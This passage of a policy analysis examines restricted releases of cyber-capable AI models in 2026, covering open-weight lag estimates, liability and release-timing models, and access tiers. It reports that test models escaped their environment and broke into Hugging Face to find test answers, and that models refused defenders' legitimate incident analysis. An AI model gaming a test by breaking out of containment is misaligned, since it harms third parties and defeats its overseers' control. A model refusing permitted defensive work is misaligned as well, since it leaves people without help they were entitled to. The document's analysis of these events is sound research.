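In this ranking, public release means publishing the weights, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI kept their general releases on their own servers. The ranking is therefore more relevant to release decisions by companies such as Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, than to the decision to release Fable 5.

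### How far behind are open-weight models?

An open-weight model is an obvious substitute for a restricted one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in cyber skills. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and also ran it on simulated company networks. It then looked for the earliest closed model that did about as well as each open-weight one. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on the short tasks, but on the networks it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI gives the network results less weight because it had few networks. Barry's later *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*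 uses Epoch AI's index of cyber skills to estimate the lag for the newer GLM-5.3.

Putting the AISI figure into Commey's formula would mean assuming that attackers need five and a half months on average to find a substitute. λ would then be about 2.2 instead of 0.95, and the chance that a half-year head start works would fall from 0.60 to 0.48. The chance that attackers find a substitute before the 24-week window ends would rise from 35% to 63%.

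But the lag measures the time between the releases of two models with similar scores, whereas Commey's λ concerns the time until a particular attacker can do a particular job. That time can be longer than the lag, because an attacker who downloads a model must also be able to run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3, its model of July 2026, and most criminals do not have those. The time can also be shorter, because an attacker who steals an account or gets around the safeguards of a rival's closed model need not wait for an open-weight model.

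Which models count as substitutes also depends on the task. An attacker who wanted to find only ordinary bugs did not have to wait, but one who wanted Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits had to wait for a much better model. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict how soon open-weight models would match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Competing models apparently had not caught up with the frontier by late July, more than three months after Glasswing began. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the most recent frontier models.

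A constant rate also implies that attackers could find a substitute early. With an average wait of five and a half months, they have a 17% chance of finding one in the first month. That chance would be zero if open-weight models were their only route and trailed by at least four months.

Closed models have also kept improving. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards off, OpenAI's two newest models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best model in the summer, never did. An open-weight model that catches up with Mythos Preview will therefore still be behind the models the best-equipped defenders use, but it could still threaten an organisation that hasn't patched the flaws Mythos Preview could exploit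 in April.

### Making defenders use the time

Commey recommends waiting for patching milestones, but this removes the pressure that a fixed deadline puts on defenders. Making defenders liable for breaches would give them another reason to patch quickly.

In *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2026) models a bank and an attacker who both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs what it finds, while the attacker needs only one flaw to break in. A head start gives the bank time to search, and liability determines how hard it searches. A bank that pays for only part of the harm will search less than one that pays for all of it.

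Gans finds that partial liability can be better than making the bank pay for everything, even with a head start. An attacker who expects the bank to remove its flaws quickly has a reason to hurry, and the bank's extra spending can then exceed the harm it prevents.

In a hypothetical example, a breach costs the bank and its customers 100 in total, and the bank can search modestly or intensively.

| Bank's search | Cost of the search | Chance of a breach if the attacker takes its time | Chance of a breach if the attacker hurries |
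| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modest | 5 | 30% | 33% |
| Intensive | 15 | 15% | 22% |

Hurrying gains the attacker 3 percentage points against a modest search and 7 against an intensive one. If hurrying is worth the effort only for a gain of at least 5 points, the attacker hurries only when it expects an intensive search.

A fully liable bank searches intensively whatever the attacker does, because this gives it a lower expected cost than a modest search would: 30 instead of 35 if the attacker takes its time, and 37 instead of 38 if the attacker hurries. The attacker expects this and hurries, so the total cost is 37. A bank that pays for 60% of the harm searches modestly in either case, so the attacker takes its time and the total cost is 35. The fully liable bank would also be better off if it could promise to search less, but the attacker would have no reason to believe the promise.

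A long head start changes the result, because an attacker who does not yet have the model gains nothing by hurrying. Suppose that by the end of the head start, an intensive search has reduced the chance of a breach to 10%, and a modest search has reduced it to 25%. The intensive search now costs 25 in total, and the modest one 30. The fully liable bank therefore searches intensively, while the bank that pays 60% still searches modestly.

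This fits Gans's result that a longer preparation window never lowers the best level of liability, and that full liability is best when the window is long enough. But a longer window also delays the benefits of access for everyone else, so a shorter window with partial liability may still be better. The more valuable wide access is, the stronger the case for a shorter window and for partial liability.

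Gans also finds that when AI makes both sides better at searching, staged access becomes the best policy in more situations, although the windows need not get longer. A more capable model therefore does not necessarily need a longer restriction.

These results hold when the bank starts out only slightly exposed. They may not hold for the slow organisations that Murphy and Stone worry about.

A developer that bears more of the harm becomes more cautious about release, but a bank that bears more of it has a stronger reason to pay for early access to the model. Stricter liability for banks would therefore probably increase defensive demand and the income a developer can earn from a restricted programme.

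Holding open-source volunteers liable would be more likely to make them stop publishing software than patch it faster. Small organisations may also be unable to afford better protection, however much they stand to lose. *Strategic commitments shape collective cybersecurity under AI inequality* (Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues, 2026) models a population of defenders who copy whatever seems to work for others. In the model, when strong defence is expensive, most defenders settle for weak defence and attacks continue.

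Adding a few defenders who always choose strong defence leads some others to choose it too, but it does not make the population better off overall because strong defence still costs too much. Paying those few defenders' extra costs does make the population better off. Anthropic's credits covered only part of such costs.

### Rivals who will not wait

Landolt, Commey and Gans all leave out competition between developers. Qi focuses on it in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (March 2026). In the paper, two firms each improve a model over time and choose when to release it, and the first to release wins the larger share of the market. Each firm would prefer to wait but gains by releasing just before the other, so both release too early.

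In Qi's numerical example, the first firm to release gets 70% of the market. The best release time for society is 2.64, in arbitrary units, but a firm with no rival would release at 2.40 and two competing firms would release at 0.38. Almost nine-tenths of the gap between 0.38 and 2.64 comes from the fear of being second, and the rest comes from ignoring harm to others. Charging each firm for the full harm its release causes delays release only to 0.78. If real competition resembles this example, stricter liability for developers would not be enough to make them wait.

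Qi also finds that limited early releases get shorter as the advantage of being first grows, and that firms release earlier when there are more of them. Both findings fit the events of spring 2026 fairly well, but so do many other explanations.

Qi's model is hard to apply to hacking skills, mainly because Qi assumes that an AI system becomes less harmful as its developer improves it, until a perfect one does no harm. A system that is better at writing exploits is more dangerous, other things being equal. Waiting helps only if the developer spends the time on safeguards or defenders spend it on repairs.

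Qi finds that compulsory waiting periods can backfire. If a firm has to stop improving its model when it submits it for review, it submits earlier and releases a worse model. Qi accepts that this problem disappears if the firm can keep working during the review. During a head start for defenders, most of the useful work is repairing their own software, which they can do just as well with a model that is no longer being improved.

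### Comparing the assumptions with the first data

The models of Landolt and colleagues, Commey and Gans give different advice partly because they describe different attackers and defenders.

| Model | Who defends | What ends the head start | How the attacker responds to defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landolt and colleagues | One defender, whose patches go to all users | The developer's release | Chooses its best step each week, and can exploit published patches |
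| Commey | Selected defenders, while others look for substitutes | The release or a substitute, whichever comes first | Does not respond |
| Gans | One bank | The end of the window | Hurries when it expects more repairs |

The 24 weeks are the best window only if attackers find no substitute in that time. Commey's chances of success are probably too high where a patch shows attackers how to build an exploit, and Gans's bank can repair its own software without waiting for anyone else. A better model would combine the substitute with the published patch, and would include many defenders who patch at different speeds and a developer that earns money from some of them.

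Mosk offers the first real data on how attackers behaved during a head start. Before Glasswing, attackers exploited about 1.4% of the partners' published vulnerabilities within a month. That share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to Chinese firms. Most of the fall was in flaws that attackers were already using when the software's maker published them. The partners also fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, although they had many more to fix.

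This is less encouraging than it sounds, because the number of exploited vulnerabilities did not change. The share can fall simply because partners published more flaws. If a firm goes from 100 published flaws to 250 and attackers exploit the same number, the share falls by 60% even though no attacks were prevented. The data are still reassuring about Rescorla's worry that publishing flaws would help attackers more than defenders, since there is no sign that the extra publications led to more attacks in the first months.

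Mosk also cannot test the main prediction of Landolt and colleagues, a fall from 0.34 to 0.27 relative to giving the model to everyone at once. Mosk compares firms that had Mythos Preview with firms that did not, and nobody observed what would have happened if Anthropic had given it to everyone in April.

The data show a benefit that none of the models includes. Independent researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, had to compete with the partners' new tool. Those who had worked only on the partners' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. Some firms that Anthropic had left out got more help from these researchers because their competitors had the model.

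## Tighter controls and wider tiers, July to December 2026

From July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic let more defenders into their restricted programmes while putting tighter limits on their newest models. Defenders complained that the models refused too much legitimate work. But models being tested had started breaking into real companies' systems, which made it harder to argue for fewer safeguards.

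### Refusals during an attack

The July break-in at Hugging Face gave both sides an example to cite. OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws with the usual filters turned off. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the models had escaped the test environment and broken into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

Hugging Face had already noticed the intruder, and its staff wanted to use AI agents to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 actions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company first sent this material to commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests. Fortune (2026) later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Trying both probably made little difference, since Fable routes most requests about cyberattacks to an Opus model.

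The staff then switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days, so the refusals probably didn't delay Hugging Face much.

A filter that checks only the request has little evidence of the user's intent in such a case. An investigator might submit a log of attack commands to understand a break-in, and a criminal might submit the same log to find out why an attack failed. Suppose that of every 1,000 people who submit such logs, 990 are defenders and ten are attackers. Blocking everyone would stop the attackers but inconvenience the defenders, while allowing everyone would help the attackers. The developer can do better only by knowing who the user is.

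That is an argument for vetting, but the vetting has to happen before the attack. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access programme only afterwards and urged other defenders to apply. Hugging Face instead advised defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines. This also keeps stolen passwords and the attacker's data from leaving the organisation. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models.

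Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, was less restrained. He told Forlini (2026) that open models "let us do that work without asking anyone's permission" (*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). His view is to be expected, since Hugging Face's business depends on open models. David Sacks, the Trump adviser, argued on social media that limiting American models on tasks that Chinese models readily perform only makes the United States less competitive.

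Sacks is probably right about reading attack logs. The task gives an attacker little, and anyone can download a model that does it. His argument is weaker for writing exploits, where the best open-weight models were still months behind. It also leaves out the possibility that filters much like the ones that obstructed the investigation might have stopped the attack. OpenAI concluded from later tests that its normal safeguards would have prevented the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI claimed only that those safeguards would have detected it.

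Other defenders complained too. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from all the leading models. Willison thought the Hugging Face case was the strongest evidence yet that unequal access to models was making software harder to secure. It is much less clear how many defenders moved to Chinese open-weight models. Hugging Face is one well-documented case, and it was unusually well placed to switch.

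### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

On 10 August OpenAI split Daybreak, its programme for defenders, into two access tiers. Daybreak Blue offers GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, without its system-level cyber filters. Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for security work, which can confirm that an exploit works and do more advanced research on vulnerabilities.

OpenAI needed a second model because there are two ways a request can fail. A separate filter may block it, or the model may decline because of its own training. Turning off the filter does nothing about the training. OpenAI tested this with requests for advanced security work, such as combining several flaws into one attack or getting around a login:

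| Model and access | Share of requests answered |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier specialised model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

These requests are probably advanced work, as Axios describes them, because OpenAI recommends Daybreak Blue for reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to break-ins. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes them as requests that defenders usually make, but Blue would be almost useless if that were true. An investigator in Hugging Face's position would presumably have needed only Blue.

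The difference in refusal rates between the two specialised models is good evidence that security customers can change a product. Researchers had complained of "persistent refusals" with the earlier model, and OpenAI trained a successor that cut the share of refused requests from about 43% to 5%. But only vetted users could use the successor, while ordinary customers got a model that refused nearly all of the same requests.

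OpenAI also found a way to reach organisations that would never apply for access. In *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), it invited approved security firms, including Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare, to build the restricted models into their own products and services. The security firms keep the access, and their customers receive the findings and help with repairs.

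Anthropic announced much the same arrangement for Claude Mythos 5 eleven days later. It argued that the risk is greatest when a user can steer the model directly. A tool that returns only a patch or a security alert is much less useful to a criminal. Anthropic also began running Claude Security's scans on Mythos 5, charging only the ordinary usage rates.

A hospital that already buys security from a large firm probably benefits more from this arrangement than from an invitation to apply, because it does not need AI specialists or a place in a vetting queue. Somebody still has to install the patches. The arrangement also brings more business to large security firms, several of which had held early access since April.

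### Access that a developer can take away

In July, OpenAI told individual members of Trusted Access that they would need a physical security key, to guard against stolen accounts. The key is a device that proves the user's identity at login and holds a secret that cannot be copied off it. Anyone without one would go back to the ordinary models. *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the deadline as 1 September, but OpenAI's help page later listed 1 October. Organisations follow a separate procedure.

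This kind of key protects against a criminal who tricks a researcher into typing a password on a fake website, but not against a dishonest approved user.

Some researchers lost access in August for reasons unrelated to their conduct. Five of them told TechCrunch that OpenAI had revoked their membership, according to SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*. OpenAI blamed a technical error. On its help page, it apologises for what seems to be the same episode and says it removed the affected Daybreak Blue accounts after correcting a fault in its verification process.

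That wording suggests that the fault had let people in without a proper check, and that OpenAI deliberately removed them once it found out. Either way, they had to reapply under the current rules with no guarantee of approval, so a legitimate researcher could permanently lose access because of OpenAI's mistake.

Automatic monitoring can also interrupt a defender's work. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a guide for programmers, says the company may temporarily cut off a customer whose traffic looks suspicious, and that it sometimes flags honest security work. Customers who want access back in less than seven days must appeal. If a customer has not given each of its own users a separate identifier, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation. A security firm that serves fifty hospitals through one account could then lose the model for all fifty because of one hospital's requests. A seven-day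 suspension could outlast an entire attack, since the intruder at Hugging Face moved through several of the company's systems in a weekend.

A developer that can cut off a criminal's access to a restricted model can also cut off a defender's, but nobody can take away a model that a defender runs on its own machines. A sensible security team would probably use a restricted model to find flaws in quiet times and keep a weaker open-weight model for emergencies. Commey listed users' dependence as one of the benefits of controlled access for developers. Refusals and suspensions reduce that benefit, so developers have a commercial reason to make both rarer for vetted customers.

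### The limits on Astra

OpenAI was much more cautious with Astra, its next general model. By 10 August it had halted some internal work with a new model because of the cyber threat it might pose, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026). On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused parts of its training for two weeks. Its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, were still on hold.

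OpenAI paused partly to follow its own rules. It had concluded that Astra was its first model to pose a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, explains that the company's Preparedness Framework committed it to pausing development at that level while it worked out further safeguards. Anthropic had no such obligation when it restricted Mythos Preview in April. OpenAI denied that the new controls were a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, though it said the incident had made them more urgent.

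OpenAI expected the new controls to increase the computing needed for parts of its training by about 20%. If monitoring raises an alarm that staff cannot dismiss within 30 minutes, they must stop the run. These measures deal with models that act on their own, so they would have been worthwhile even if no criminal had wanted to use Astra. They also had little effect on security customers. OpenAI kept working on products throughout and launched GPT-5.6-Cyber eight days before it announced the pause.

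In September OpenAI said that it would soon release Astra broadly but would limit the strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers. It said the model could find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Fouad Matin, who in April had objected to "picking winners and losers", explained the limits to reporters. He said the capabilities would help defenders but could also make attackers more effective without the right safeguards.

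OpenAI admitted that the limits would prevent some legitimate defensive work. At least for the strongest functions, it chose caution over meeting demand. It also warned that Astra's safeguards might slow, pause or stop ordinary customers' harmless tasks, including long ones unrelated to security, which is a real defect in a product meant to work for hours unattended.

Still, OpenAI offered an ordinary version to everyone and a less restricted one to a few, much as Anthropic had done with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI also had reasons besides public safety to be careful, since in June the government had taken a rival's best model offline, and in July OpenAI's own models had broken into another company.

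The limits lasted into the autumn. Daybreak Blue members could use Astra only with its standard safeguards, while Red members could get fewer refusals. OpenAI said it was working to extend this to Blue, and meanwhile offered Blue members fewer refusals on two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI also rated Critical, required separate approval even for organisations already in Red and accepted requests only from network addresses registered in advance. Defenders' demand had produced another specialised model, but far fewer defenders could use it.

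### Anthropic's three tiers

On 6 October Anthropic merged Project Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program. Every tier of the new programme included Claude Mythos 5.1, according to Claims Journal.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can join |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defense | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware and similar work | Security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, open-source maintainers, and researchers with a record of reported vulnerabilities |
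| Red Team | The same, plus authorised test attacks on systems | Organisations only |
| Specialized | Testing safety-critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks, with the fewest restrictions | A small group that Anthropic vets together with the US government, including existing Glasswing members |

This answered several complaints from the spring. A community bank's security team no longer had to wait for Anthropic to invite it, and a company that wanted help investigating a break-in had an obvious place to apply, though it had to apply before the break-in happened. Anthropic had planned in June to extend Mythos-class abilities through this programme, so the complaints may have affected the timing and design more than the decision to do it.

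The entry rules still leave people out. Asking researchers for a record of reported vulnerabilities is an easy way to check their skill and honesty, but newcomers have to build that record with a weaker model. Saxe expected students and hobbyists to invent many of the best defensive tools, and most of them would not meet this requirement. Self-employed testers cannot join the Red Team tier.

The June directive that cut off every user of Mythos 5 helps explain the government's part in the Specialized tier. Officials are less likely to object to a user they helped approve, so joint vetting probably protects Anthropic against another sudden ban. In return, the government gains influence over which companies get the least restricted version. That could be a problem for foreign banks and utilities, some of which had already waited longer than American ones to regain access.

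Customers also seem to have won a concession on monitoring. In June, Anthropic applied its 30-day data retention rule even to vetted defenders. For Mythos 5.2, it lets eligible members of the verification programme keep an existing arrangement under which it stores none of their data. The exception lasts until Anthropic has a system that can monitor prompts stored on customers' own infrastructure.

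*Asymmetry by Design* warned in 2025 that customers' dislike of being watched would push competing developers to monitor less. The exception is small and temporary, and it covers only customers Anthropic has vetted. But those customers have access to Anthropic's most capable cyber model, so gaps in the records matter more for them than for anyone else.

### The November pause

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed several delays, which some news reports treated as one. The company put off training its next model by at least six weeks, to January (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). It had also limited its own staff's use of a frontier model while it tested the model further, and had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers.

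The release pause matters most for this question. It has no fixed end date, while the training delay has a target. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Models that Anthropic had already released, such as Fable 5.2, stayed on sale.

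Anthropic made the end of the pause depend on its own filters. As in April, it did not require that defenders finish patching first. A pause may still give defenders more time as a side effect, but most of them do not know how much time they have.

Amodei called the delays costly, and he also wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened that morning (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). One morning's price is weak evidence, since rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in breaking encryption had circulated over the weekend. Shareholders may also have liked the lower risk of a disaster or another ban.

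Anthropic could afford to wait. It had raised $81 billion on the stock market less than two weeks earlier, although its computing bills over the following years were larger still. Amodei had called for slower progress in September, before the share sale, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he acknowledged that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom. That counts against the suspicion that Anthropic postponed its caution until it had the money.

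Anthropic's staffing changes are a better test of its seriousness. It had moved dozens of engineers from building and running models to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. Those people are expensive, and moving them slows work on the next product.

### Does income from vetted users make waiting easier?

While general release is on hold, a developer can still sell a new model to vetted customers. Those customers already pay for the current model, so only their additional spending would offset the income lost from the delay.

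If a new general model raised Anthropic's sales by 5%, each week of waiting would cost about $78 million in revenue, based on the October run-rate of about $81 billion a year. If 1,000 vetted organisations each spent $2 million a year, and early access to the new model made them spend 20% more, Anthropic would gain about $8 million a week, a tenth of the revenue it would forgo. Covering half of the loss would take about 5,000 such customers.

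In the model of Landolt and colleagues, this would reduce the weekly cost of delay from 0.05 to 0.045. A developer would then accept a 24-week head start if it bore at least 31% of the harm from release, instead of 34%. Income from vetted users could therefore change the decision only of a developer that was already close to waiting. The numbers are guesses, but they would have to be wrong by a large factor before security customers could pay for a long pause.

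According to Amodei, caution also benefits Anthropic commercially because many people join for its safety practices. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and believes that competitors then copy the practices. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have the same effect. Anthropic can also lose staff and reputation if people doubt its commitment to safety. According to Nolan, several prominent safety researchers had recently broken with Anthropic, a coalition had declared that it was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day of its stock market debut. Keeping its staff and reputation was probably a stronger reason to pause than anything it could earn from a few thousand security teams.

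### More attacks in the autumn

In September, Axios described a growing wave of attacks that used AI. By the end of November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and security companies were tracking a rise in AI-assisted attacks, according to CyberScoop.

By July, at least one attacker had used an AI agent to carry out an entire ransomware attack, which locks up a victim's data and demands payment. Forlini reports that the security company Sysdig documented the attack and called it the first fully autonomous one. Sysdig soon found a new version that targeted companies' own trained AI models, which are expensive to replace.

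Nobody knows how many attacks there would have been if defenders hadn't had months to prepare, so the rise in attacks doesn't show that the head start failed. If attacks tripled but would otherwise have quadrupled, early patching prevented a quarter of the attacks that would have happened, but a count of attacks would show only the tripling.

Supporters of restriction could draw the opposite conclusion, because the reports of a rise came months after Glasswing began, and that delay roughly matches the estimated lag of open-weight models. But their argument holds only if the attackers needed the exploit-writing skill that had made Mythos Preview alarming. If a much weaker model could carry out an attack, restricting Mythos Preview could not have prevented it, and releasing Mythos Preview in April might not have caused many more attacks of that kind.

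Counts of attacks are also hard to compare. A company may report a breach long after it happened, a single flaw in a popular product can produce hundreds of reports, and investigators often cannot tell whether an attacker used AI. The case for stricter identity checks and security keys has clearer support, since Mitchell describes criminals' growing use of phishing kits and markets for resold accounts.

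Researchers could learn more by tracing individual attacks. They would need to know which flaw the attacker used, whether a defender with early access had found it first, and whether the victim could have installed a patch in time. Mosk's comparison of firms with and without early access could also be extended to cover the autumn.
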